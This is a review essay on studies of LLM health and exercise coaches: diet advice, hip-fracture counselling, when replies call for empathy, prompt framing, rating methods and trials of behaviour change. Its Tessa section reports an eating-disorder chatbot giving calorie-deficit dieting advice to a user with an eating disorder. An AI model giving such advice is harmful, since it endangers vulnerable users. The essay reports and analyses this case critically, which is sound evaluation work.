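*ChatGPT-4o and 4o1 Preview as Dietary Support Tools* (2025) compared GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model also from OpenAI, with two dietitians at Eucalyptus, a company that prescribes weight-loss drugs online. In November 2024, the models and the dietitians answered the same ten questions, which dietitians at the company had based on common themes among their patients. Five were broad, such as what to do when weight loss stalls, and five were narrow, such as whether a creatine supplement could be causing nausea in someone taking Ozempic.

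All four received the same profile of an invented patient, Sarah, a 52-year-old project manager with high blood pressure and sleep apnoea. Each answer could be at most 200 words long. Four other dietitians, who did not know who had written the answers, scored them from 0 to 10 on scientific correctness, comprehensibility, actionability and empathy.

Neither dietitian scored significantly higher than GPT-4o or o1-preview on any question or criterion. GPT-4o scored significantly higher than both dietitians on a question about artificial sweeteners, and higher than one of them on the question about supplements. o1-preview scored higher than one dietitian on a question about carbohydrates. GPT-4o also scored higher than both dietitians on actionability, but the four did not differ significantly on empathy or correctness.

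The p-values make these leads look more certain than they are. Judging by the reported effect sizes, the tests used 64 scores per question, 16 for each writer, and treated them as independent, although each assessor gave four of each writer's 16. The results don't establish parity either, because there were only two dietitians, and they differed significantly from each other on a question about fasting. The paper also reports that no median score fell below 7 but lists a median of 5 for one dietitian. Four of the five authors had worked for Eucalyptus or been paid to advise it.

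The study tested whether the writers used the facts they were given, but hardly tested whether they asked for missing information. In one question, Sarah feels low on energy and sometimes lightheaded since Ozempic reduced her appetite. She may be eating too little, or, if she takes blood pressure medicine, the dose may have become too strong as she eats less and loses weight. Her profile doesn't list her medicines, so a careful answer would ask about them. The instructions allowed this, but none of the criteria explicitly rewarded it, and a question gives Sarah less to act on than a list of high-protein snacks. GPT-4o's median for this answer was 7, compared with 8.5 and 8 for the dietitians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

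### Advice after a hip fracture

A larger study, *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), counted unsafe answers instead of averaging scores. In May 2026, the researchers put 42 questions about recovery after hip surgery to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The prompt asked for accurate, safe and easy-to-understand guidance, including an explanation of which warning signs need a doctor. Two orthopaedic surgeons and a nursing expert classed an answer as unsafe if any part of it could plausibly cause harm or delay proper care.

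By majority vote, 199 of the 210 answers (94.8%) met the safety criterion. The 11 failures all came from three questions.

| Subject of the question | Chatbots that failed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in and out of bed soon after surgery | All five | A general rule to move the good leg first, without enough about supervision or how much weight the leg could bear |
| Early thigh exercises | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek | A fixed number of repetitions, with too little allowance for pain, frailty or fatigue |
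| Joint stiffness | ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek | Heat, massage or warm water, without enough warning about wounds, swelling or infection |

Most of these answers would have suited some patients, but they failed because they left out the conditions under which the advice was safe. If the failures had been random, the chance of all five chatbots failing the same question would have been far below one in a thousand. The chatbots probably shared a weakness, so a patient who checked ChatGPT's advice about getting out of bed by asking Gemini would have got similar advice.

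The 94.8% may be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues told the chatbots to be safe, which most patients don't do, and didn't test the questions without that instruction. They also dropped 14 candidate questions because the answers depended on the individual or needed a specialist, and 11 more for being too narrow or detailed. Those are the questions on which general advice is most likely to be wrong for the person asking. No surgeon, nurse or physiotherapist answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the chatbots were more or less safe than a professional.

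Only 2 of the 210 answers were easy enough for a reader at sixth-grade level, the usual target for patient leaflets. Even sound advice doesn't fit a frail 80-year-old if she can't follow it.

### When a question calls for sympathy

Sympathy can also be out of place. Someone who asks how often to check her blood sugar wants a number, and a paragraph about how hard diabetes must be gets in the way. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a question whether the reply should contain empathy. They considered two kinds, emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern) and interpretation (showing an understanding of the person's feelings or situation). By their rules, a man who asks how to tell whether knee pain from working out means torn cartilage needs neither, while a woman whose migraines keep her from her hobbies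 needs some acknowledgement of what that is like.

Two people without medical training labelled 1,296 questions that patients had sent to doctors online. They agreed on 76% of the questions about emotional reactions (kappa 0.52) and 69% about interpretations (0.40), so people also often disagree on the labels. GPT-4o labelled the same questions and matched the two people on just over 80% of those they had agreed on.

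When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, it had often identified distress where they found none. One of the researchers examined 45 disagreements over whether a symptom or hardship was affecting someone emotionally, and concluded that GPT-4o had misclassified physical discomfort as distress in at least three quarters of them. But in 40% of 25 disagreements over serious symptoms, GPT-4o had correctly identified a serious illness that the annotators had missed. Culture may explain some of the other disagreements, because both annotators were from Pakistan and GPT-4o was trained mostly on Western text.

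Human professionals tend to make the opposite mistake. Randhawa and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians missed 70% to 90% of the openings that patients gave them for empathy. Most of the studies in earlier sections scored every reply for empathy, whatever the client had asked. This penalises a coach who simply answers a practical question, but not a model that sympathises when sympathy is uncalled for. Researchers could avoid this by scoring empathy only in replies to messages that people have already judged to call for it. The questions in this study were for doctors, and GPT-4o labelled them rather than answering them, so we don't yet know how often an LLM coach sympathises when it shouldn't.

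### How the wording of a question changes the advice

The advice also depends on how the client asks. Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, who also reviewed prompt design for health coaching chatbots, tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Prompt Framing on AI-Generated Health Coaching*. They wrote low-risk and high-risk scenarios about exercise, eating and stress, and put them to a chatbot (not named in their conference abstract) in plain or structured form. A structured question stated who was asking, their goal, the chatbot's role, the tone and evidence they expected, and exactly what they wanted to know. Reviewers scored the 72 responses on fidelity to good coaching, accuracy, safety and tone, without knowing which form of question had produced each one.

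Structured questions raised the median score from 2.83 to 3.83, and fidelity improved most. The share of responses that cited institutional or academic sources rose from 22% to 67%. Leaving out the part about tone and evidence lowered the score by 1.17 points, more than the 1-point difference between structured and plain questions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from telling the chatbot how to answer, which a developer can do once in the system prompt. In the high-risk scenarios, accuracy and tone stayed high but safety fell, so a client could not have told from the way the advice sounded that it was less safe.

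A client who knows what to mention will get better advice from a general chatbot than one who doesn't. Human coaches and GPTCoach reduce this difference by asking about the client's circumstances first. A study that gives the model a complete client profile doesn't test whether it can gather this information.

### The Tessa chatbot

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried a chatbot called Tessa. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was promoting it as a way to prevent eating disorders while closing its telephone helpline. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving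 her screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the charity had announced its plans for the chatbot less than a week earlier.

Tessa, often cited as a warning about LLMs, combined a rule-based coach with a generative AI feature. Psychologists had designed and tested the original coach, which could send only prewritten replies. A NEDA spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database said it was not ChatGPT. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added the generative feature to answer users' questions. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive denied that anyone had told the charity about it. Michigan Public doesn't identify the model used, so the case can't be counted as evidence against GPT.

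Prewritten text did not guarantee safety either. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity had complained that Tessa was urging her to replace crisps with "healthy" snacks. Cass attributed those lines to the script, but one of the psychologists denied that her team had written them.

Tessa gave Maxwell ordinary dieting advice that dietitians might have rated highly as an answer to Sarah, but it was harmful because of who was asking. NEDA's spokesperson had pointed out that 375 of the 700 women who tested Tessa gave it a 100% helpful rating, but the version that the psychologists tested had only prewritten replies. Ratings of a coach are no longer evidence about its safety after someone changes how it writes its messages.

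### Errors by newer coaches and by people

In *Real world safety of an artificial intelligence assistant*, Griffiths, Henderson and colleagues studied a weight-management programme whose patients took anti-obesity drugs. The programme's human coaches checked 26,654 conversations with its AI assistant between September 2024 and September 2025, and rated 99% of them safe and 99% accurate. Depending on the rounding, the coaches didn't rate about 130 to 400 conversations safe, and the paper doesn't describe what went wrong in them. The people reporting these results were close to the product, which makes independent checks more important.

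The assistant was supposed to offer lifestyle support and avoid medical advice, but clients brought up medical matters anyway. In a sample of 576 conversations, 15% were about side effects or other medication questions. Separately, 4% of all conversations contained signs of clinical risk that coaches had to pass on to a clinician. Developers who decide that a coach won't deal with illness still have to plan for clients who mention it.

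These numbers are hard to interpret without a figure for human coaches, which the studies of FITTER, the hip-fracture chatbots and the weight-management assistant did not measure. If 5% of an LLM coach's answers are unsafe, it is safer than human coaches only if more than 5% of theirs are. The review by Lai and colleagues includes two small comparisons with opposite results. Saraç and colleagues (2025) found an expert's weight-management plan safer than three by AI systems, but one plan is too few to estimate how often experts make mistakes. Haag and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's exercise recommendations for invented cardiac patients scored higher for appropriateness than those of health professionals.

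### Whether ratings catch unsafe advice

An average score can obscure rare errors. If 19 replies out of 20 score 5 for safety and one scores 1, the average is still 4.8. A small study may also include no unsafe replies. If 5% of a model's answers were unsafe, ten questions would produce no unsafe answers about 60% of the time. Ten safe answers in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

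Raters can also miss errors in the material they review. A language model checked FITTER's 400 plans against safety limits based on each patient's record and found no violation in 98.5% of them. Clinicians reviewed 80 of the plans, with one clinician per plan. They were asked whether the activities were free of safety concerns, and answered yes for 51 plans, partly for 27 and no for 2. Li and colleagues count each "partly" as half a yes, which gives 80.6%, 18 points below the model's figure. Counting only the clear yes answers gives 64%, about 35 points below it.

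FITTER's design helps explain the gap. Before releasing a plan, it used fixed rules to correct violations of limits that came from the same record. Without that step, the share of cancer patients' plans that passed fell from 99% to 62%. The corrections dealt with the kind of error that the model checked for, while the clinicians could think of dangers that weren't on any list. The clinicians accepted 37 plans as written and 35 with a suggested change, and rejected 8.

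Clinicians, too, can't object to a plan because of a fact they weren't given. If a rater doesn't know that the runner takes insulin, the plan will look like a good beginner's programme. It will also score well with an LLM judge that rates how well a reply fits its context. Even with full information, omissions are easy to overlook. Zaleski and colleagues (2024), whose study is also covered in the review by Lai and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's exercise recommendations were 90.7% accurate but only 41.2% comprehensive. A rater who checked only whether each statement was true would miss most of their faults.

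### What evaluation frameworks would test

Most published tests of exercise coaches are weak on these points. Lai and colleagues scored 20 such tests on five basic features, such as using real user data and comparing the coach with an expert or another system. The median score was 2.5 out of 5, and fewer than half of the tests reported how well their raters agreed. Lai and colleagues propose replacing broad rating scales with many small yes-or-no questions. A question like "Does the plan avoid loading the injured knee?" depends less on the rater's personal judgment than a safety score from 1 to 5.

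The reviewers in the wording experiment and the coaches who checked the weight-management assistant both used the FAST framework, which Neary, Fulton and colleagues developed at two companies for a weight-loss coach (*Think FAST*, 2025). Reviewers mark each conversation acceptable or unacceptable on fidelity, accuracy, safety and tone. For fidelity, they check whether the coach explored the client's circumstances, barriers and preferences before giving advice. This covers the questions a coach should have asked, which the weight-loss comparison left out. For safety, they check whether the coach noticed signs of physical or mental risk and responded properly. An early version had a middle score for "concerning" replies, but the team removed it so that reviewers had to decide whether a reply was good enough to send. Neary and colleagues had not yet validated FAST or measured whether reviewers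 agree when using it.

The largest test so far, *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), is automated. The Chinese fitness company Keep and a Beijing sports university created it, and they are a different team from the one behind FITTER. It has 809 questions about training plans, exercise data and general health knowledge. The criteria for a plan include whether it suits the person's ability, injuries, equipment and surroundings. Three LLM judges score each open answer, and the answer gets zero if at least two of them flag a serious danger.

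That rule could let dangerous advice through. If each judge independently spots a given hazard half the time, at least two of the three will spot it only half the time. Acting on a single flag would catch it 87.5% of the time but would also raise more false alarms. On 300 criteria, the judges came within 0.2 points of human experts' reference scores between 62% and 76% of the time. Individual experts did so 81% to 86% of the time, though the reference scores were based partly on their own.

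The test compared 15 models and no human coaches. Claude 4.6 Opus came first with 0.943, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.929. GPT-6 came last with 0.875, although it is newer than both. It may be worse at these tasks, but the judges may also have favored the top two models, because GPT-5.2 was itself a judge and another judge came from the same family as Claude 4.6 Opus. The ranking is weak evidence about which model to use, since the judges' own scores varied by 0.09 to 0.21 between runs, more than the gap between first and last place.

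Developers can also check messages before clients see them. For *Bloom* (2025), the phone app that contains GPTCoach, the team asked experts to look for ways the coach could do harm, and sorted the dangers into five categories, including unsafe exercise, body image and medical advice. An LLM screens every message for each category, and the system rewrites any message the LLM flags. Such a filter might have stopped Tessa's calorie targets, but it would probably pass the running programme for the client on insulin, because nothing in the message itself is dangerous.

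To test for that kind of error, researchers could give actors or simulated clients one important fact each, such as insulin use, a recent fall or a tight budget, to reveal only if the coach asks. Human and LLM coaches would talk to the same clients, and the raters would know the hidden facts. The researchers would count how often each coach learned the hidden fact and how often each gave advice that the fact made unsafe.

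## Whether perceived empathy changes health behaviour

People go to a health coach to change what they do, but most comparisons of LLM and human coaches so far have not measured whether clients change their behaviour. A client may skip a planned walk even if the plan is safe, fits her life and comes with a kind message. An LLM coach that scored higher on empathy than human coaches would still be the worse coach if its clients walked less.

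Perceived empathy could help a client change her behaviour, because someone who feels understood may keep talking to the coach and take the advice more seriously. It could make no difference if the change comes mostly from reminders and a weekly plan. It could even make change less likely if a reassured client finds it easier to skip her next walk.

### Empathy and outcomes with human counsellors

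The evidence on human counsellors is encouraging but mostly comes from therapy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, cite a meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues (2018) that found a moderately strong correlation between therapists' empathy and their clients' outcomes. (This is not one of the two Li teams in the previous section.) The correlation doesn't show that empathy caused the improvement. A client who is getting better may see her therapist as more understanding, and a therapist may find it easier to be warm towards someone who is making progress.

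Motivational interviewing (MI) is closer to coaching. In one trial that Li and colleagues cite, MI increased the self-efficacy of people with type 2 diabetes, or their confidence that they could do what they planned. But MI also includes open questions and planning, so we can't tell from the trial how much empathy contributed.

Studies of automated coaches have the same difficulty. Chauvin and colleagues (2023) gave older French adults one session with a virtual exercise coach. They found a less directive coach more empathetic, and it increased their motivation and their confidence in overcoming barriers, but the coaches also differed in how much they steered the conversation. Brown and colleagues (2023) found that smokers felt readier and more confident to quit when a chatbot added generated reflections to its questions, but smokers who feel ready may still not quit.

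Chatbots can also change behaviour without much skill at conversation. Singh and colleagues (2023) pooled 19 trials of pre-LLM chatbots, many of which could send only fixed replies, and found that users walked an average of 735 more steps a day.

### Three GPT-4o coaches that differed in empathy

Li and colleagues tried to isolate empathy by building three versions of one exercise coach. All three ran on GPT-4o, sent messages through WhatsApp and followed the same agenda. After an opening session, the coach checked in every two days. It asked how the person had been, whether they had done their planned activity and how they had felt during it. It then updated the plan, discussed a topic from earlier sessions and offered a short relaxation exercise to anyone who reported stress.

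The team told the non-empathetic version not to express empathy. The standard version had no such instruction and relied on GPT-4o's usual warmth. During check-ins, an extra component in the empathetic version looked for remarks that invited empathy, such as "I could have done better". It then chose a type of response, such as praise or saying that the feeling was normal, using each type about as often as health professionals had in an earlier study.

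Thirty-three inactive people who wanted to exercise more began the study. Many dropped out, and the main analysis covers 13, mostly women in their twenties. Each used one version a week until they had cycled through all three twice. They reported their own step counts and answered short surveys. The last row of the table comes from a weekly survey on trust, and the three rows above it use a scale from 1 to 5.

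| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps during a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Self-efficacy | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| How empathetic the coach was | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most useful, and gave it slightly higher scores for holding their interest and relieving stress. Many of the nine people who gave exit interviews had not noticed any change in empathy. One "did not really care about it being empathetic" because the coach was there to get people moving. This fits the team's recruitment survey, whose 106 respondents tended to prefer a direct coach to an empathetic one.

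An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 237 of the conversations for warmth, understanding and exploration. The non-empathetic version scored significantly lower than the standard and empathetic versions on all three, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. The study therefore mainly compares a coach with little empathy to two coaches that had more, in similar amounts.

The larger step gains in the abstract come from the weekly changes in the table. The average changes for the empathetic and non-empathetic versions differ by 195 steps, or about two minutes of walking, and the margins around the averages are 824 to 1,346 steps. These weekly changes are too noisy to show even the study's clearest trend. Step counts rose by about 69 for each day that people spent in the study (p = 0.001), which should add 300 to 400 steps between the first and last check-in of a week, but no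 version showed an average gain of even 100 steps.

The stronger evidence for empathy comes from changes over the full six weeks. The empathetic version gained 0.011 points a day on the non-empathetic one in both intention to follow the advice (p = 0.031) and self-efficacy (p = 0.047). The total, about 0.46 points, would be a worthwhile gain, but the empathetic version had the lowest average on both measures, so it must have started behind and caught up. For intention, the figures imply that it started roughly a third of a point behind and finished about a tenth of a point ahead.

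Intention may not have risen at all. The paper reports a general decline of 0.09 points a day, which would total 3.8 points on a five-point scale over six weeks, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.009. If so, intention fell slightly with the non-empathetic version and stayed almost level with the empathetic one.

Both p-values are also just below 0.05. If the team tested all four check-in measures for both of the warmer versions, it ran eight tests. With eight independent tests and no real effects, at least one would be significant about a third of the time.

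Another problem is that everyone went through the versions in the same weekly cycle, from non-empathetic to standard to empathetic, and only the starting point varied. Unless it came first, the non-empathetic version always followed the empathetic one. Any goodwill left over from the empathetic week would have raised the non-empathetic coach's scores, which might explain why people rated it so well.

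Li and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings after conversations that Gemini had scored as warmer. The strongest correlation, between warmth and usefulness, was 0.249, so warmth accounted for about 6% of the variation in how useful people rated the advice. The warmth may not have caused the higher ratings. For example, a good walk gives the coach a reason to respond warmly, and probably also makes the person more likely to rate its advice as useful.

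People also seemed less likely to drop out after talking to the empathetic version. Of those who left early, 50% had their last conversation with the non-empathetic version, 33% with the standard one and 17% with the empathetic one. If these percentages describe the 18 people who did not finish, the numbers are 9, 6 and 3. A split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if people were equally likely to drop out after each version.

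The team's explanation is that empathy can influence people without their noticing it. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing an argument and responding to cues such as a friendly tone, which people can do without thinking about it. One participant did notice the warmth and said it made him "a little more attuned to the suggestions". The idea is plausible, but a study of 13 people is too small to show that empathy has a useful effect or to rule one out. A comparison of two versions across 13 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.84 standard deviations or larger.

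### Bloom with and without its LLM coach

The field study of *Bloom* was larger and measured activity with Apple Watches instead of asking people for their step counts. In May and June 2025, the team randomly assigned 54 adults with low or moderate activity levels to one of two versions of the phone app for four weeks. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the lock screen that grew as people completed their plans. The version given to 26 people also had Beebo, an LLM coach based on GPTCoach, which discussed their plans, changed them on request and wrote their notifications. The other 28 made their plans from a menu and got notifications from templates. They also typed answers to the questions Beebo would have asked, but the app did not use the answers.

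Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it. The app may not have caused all of the improvement. The participants had volunteered to become more active and were paid, and the earlier months included late winter, when many people walk less. The study had no group without an app to show how much participants would have improved anyway.

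Beebo did not clearly add to these gains. Daily steps increased by 692 fewer in the group with Beebo, although that group maintained its activity better, by 229 steps a day for each week of the study. Neither difference was significant. The 95% interval for the 692-step difference, uncorrected for multiple tests, runs from about 1,540 fewer steps with Beebo to 155 more. This makes a large early benefit unlikely, but a benefit that builds up over months is still possible.

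People's attitudes did improve more with Beebo. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 without Beebo, and their satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points, compared with 1.0. Ziems and colleagues call these shifts substantial but didn't test the survey results for significance, and the groups differed by only 0.4 points on each measure. Self-efficacy did not change in either group, although it was one of the two outcomes that empathy seemed to improve in the WhatsApp study.

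In interviews, participants who used Beebo often linked their new attitudes to its gentle tone. One had felt pushed by a trainer at the gym but supported by Beebo. Another came to see digging in the garden as exercise. But both groups most often credited the plans, the garden on the lock screen and the notifications with keeping them active. Beebo helped mainly by adjusting the plan, for example suggesting a walk around a shopping mall when it rained.

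A few people found Beebo too gentle. One complained that it accepted whatever he proposed and never pushed him to do more, and said "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another felt that it was talking her out of exercising when it offered to reduce her plan, though a blinded rater might have scored such offers as considerate.

The team also let Beebo write longer replies because shorter ones had seemed less empathetic and supportive in early tests. The team knew that longer replies are associated with poorer counselling, and participants later complained that Beebo was wordy and repetitive.

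People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the others. A company that judged its coach by time in the app or by users' comments would have called Beebo a clear success, but there was no sign of success in the step counts. The comparison can't isolate the effect of empathy, because Beebo also added conversation, flexible plans and personal advice. It suggests that adding all four to a good app makes little difference to physical activity in the first month.

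### A year with an app that did not hold conversations

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports the largest randomised comparison with human coaches. The team randomly referred 368 American adults who had prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes) and were overweight or obese either to an automated app with a digital scale or to a year-long programme. In the year-long programme, human coaches taught remotely, weekly at first and later once or twice a month.

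Participants succeeded if they lost at least 5% of their weight, lost at least 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. Participants also had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, throughout the year. The table combines the main results with others that the systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* took from the same trial.

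| Result | Automated app | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Succeeded overall | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Median weekly activity | 211 minutes | 174 minutes |

Mathioudakis and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin in advance at 15 percentage points below the human coaches' success rate. This was generous, since it would have allowed the app a success rate of about 17%, little more than half the coaches' rate. But the result was well inside the margin, with a lower confidence bound 8.2 points below the coaches' rate. The app's true success rate is therefore unlikely to be more than about a quarter below the coaches'.

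*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of the Sweetch app as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that get results. Sweetch used data such as a person's location, calendar and recent activity to choose a notification, then checked whether the person acted on it. The trial comparing it with human coaching began in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Readers could easily misread Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement of the result, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), as saying that a chatbot had matched human coaches.

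The company could update Sweetch during the trial, but *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) lists its main features as notifications, tracking, lessons, challenges and competitions, none of which is a conversation. The trial is therefore evidence that people can reach these goals about as often without discussing their difficulties with a human or a machine. It is not evidence that LLM coaches match human ones.

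Sweetch users seem to have valued the app's practical features most. In Lalani and colleagues' analysis of 151 users, participants most often called weight tracking, activity tracking and the scale helpful. The third of participants who opened the app on the most days had 2.6 times the odds of success of the third who used it least (95% interval 1.1 to 6.0). This doesn't show that using the app caused their success, because the most determined people may have used it more.

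Empathy may still have helped the people who had a human coach. Fewer people started the coached programme than the app programme, which could have hidden a benefit among those who did start. If everyone who succeeded had first started their programme, the success rate among starters would be 34% for the app (58 of 171) and 39% for the coaches (59 of 153). The people who started each programme may have differed, so this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. But it is compatible with the coaches helping their clients slightly more and the app reaching more people. Nobody reported how empathetic the participants found either programme.

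The trial also had no untreated group, so some participants may have succeeded without help from either programme. In a study of another automated programme, Alive-PD, people with prediabetes who received only usual care lowered their HbA1c by an average of 0.18 points in six months, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. That is close to the 0.2 that counted as success in the Sweetch trial. If many people would have succeeded anyway, two programmes of different quality could have similar success rates. Alive-PD, which set goals and gave feedback through emails and a website, lowered HbA1c by an average of 0.26 points, significantly more than usual care did.

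### What a human coach adds to an app

An older study of a weight-loss app found a clear advantage for human coaches. In *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*, Anuj Kapoor, Sridhar Narayanan and Puneet Manchanda compared about 65,000 users of HealthifyMe, an Indian app. Some had paid for Ria, an AI coach that used algorithms to suggest goals and changes in diet and exercise, and others had paid for both Ria and human coaches. Michigan Ross' *Human-AI Coaching Models Boost Weight Loss* reports that those with human coaches lost an average of 2.12 kilograms in three months, while those with Ria alone lost 1.22.

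The users chose their own plans, so those who chose a human coach may have been more determined from the start. Kapoor and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each person on the human plan with a similar person on the AI plan, using age, gender, starting weight and records of how they used the app. Matching can correct only for differences that the app recorded. For example, two women of the same age and weight might log their meals equally often, but one has just had a frightening appointment with her doctor and pays extra for a human coach. If she loses more weight, the difference will be attributed to the coach, even if the appointment was the real cause.

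A randomised trial avoids this problem. In the SMART study, half the participants started weight-loss treatment with technology alone and half with the same technology plus a human coach, and those who lost too little weight then received extra help (Northwestern University, 2024). The trial's conclusion was that technology alone can't replace human coaches in obesity treatment (Medical Xpress, 2024). Like the HealthifyMe study, SMART compared technology alone with technology plus a person, so neither study shows how an automated coach would do against a human one. The technology in SMART was also a wireless feedback system, not an LLM coach.

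Neither study shows that empathy explains the human coaches' effect. HealthifyMe users with a human coach logged food about 102 times a week, compared with 50 for the others, and set higher weight-loss targets. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Can Coach You to Lose Weight*, Narayanan suggests that some people may need empathy while losing weight, but also that people feel more accountable to a live person. Rescheduling a call takes more effort than swiping away a notification. A coach who calls every week could provide this accountability without being especially warm.

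Software can also provide some accountability. In the WhatsApp study, one participant felt pressure to exercise because the chatbot would ask about it again. If regular check-ins matter more than their wording, a developer could gain more by making them reliable than by making them warmer. Empathy could still help by keeping people in the programme long enough for the check-ins to work. *A lifestyle-based needs assessment of two European communities* cites a systematic review in which AI and human coaches produced similar health outcomes, but human coaches built better relationships, which helped people stay engaged.

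### How large a trial of empathy would have to be

None of these studies randomly assigned clients to an LLM coach or a human coach and then measured their behaviour. Some of the newest work still evaluates coaching by ratings. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (November 2026), lifestyle coaches and clinicians rated LLM-written plans for about 50 cases without knowing how the system had produced them. Some plans drew on forecasts of how the person's health would respond to new habits. The coaches rated 98.4% of these plans supportive in tone and 98.8% realistic, compared with 83.3% and 82.9% of the plans without forecasts. These ratings can't show whether anyone would follow the plans.

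A trial that measured the effect of empathy on activity would need many more people than the studies so far. The 692-step difference in the Bloom study had a standard error of 432 steps, so a study with that precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1,210 steps a day (2.8 standard errors). The earlier chatbots that Singh and colleagues reviewed added only 735 steps, and an empathetic tone presumably accounts for only part of that increase.

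If a warmer tone added 250 steps a day, researchers would need a standard error of about 89 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so they would need about 23 times as many people as Bloom had, or roughly 1,260. They would need fewer if each person tried both tones, as in the WhatsApp study, but the effect of a week with the warmer tone might carry over into the next week.

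The coaches in such a trial would also have to give the same advice. In the WhatsApp study, the empathetic version sometimes prolonged the conversation, so its users may have received more coaching as well as more empathy. Li and colleagues suggest having one system write every reply, then rewriting it in a warm or a plain style. Researchers could add a third group with human coaches who also work by text, and follow all three for several months. If the warm version raised clients' ratings of empathy but not their activity, higher empathy scores alone would be a poor reason to choose an LLM coach over a human one.
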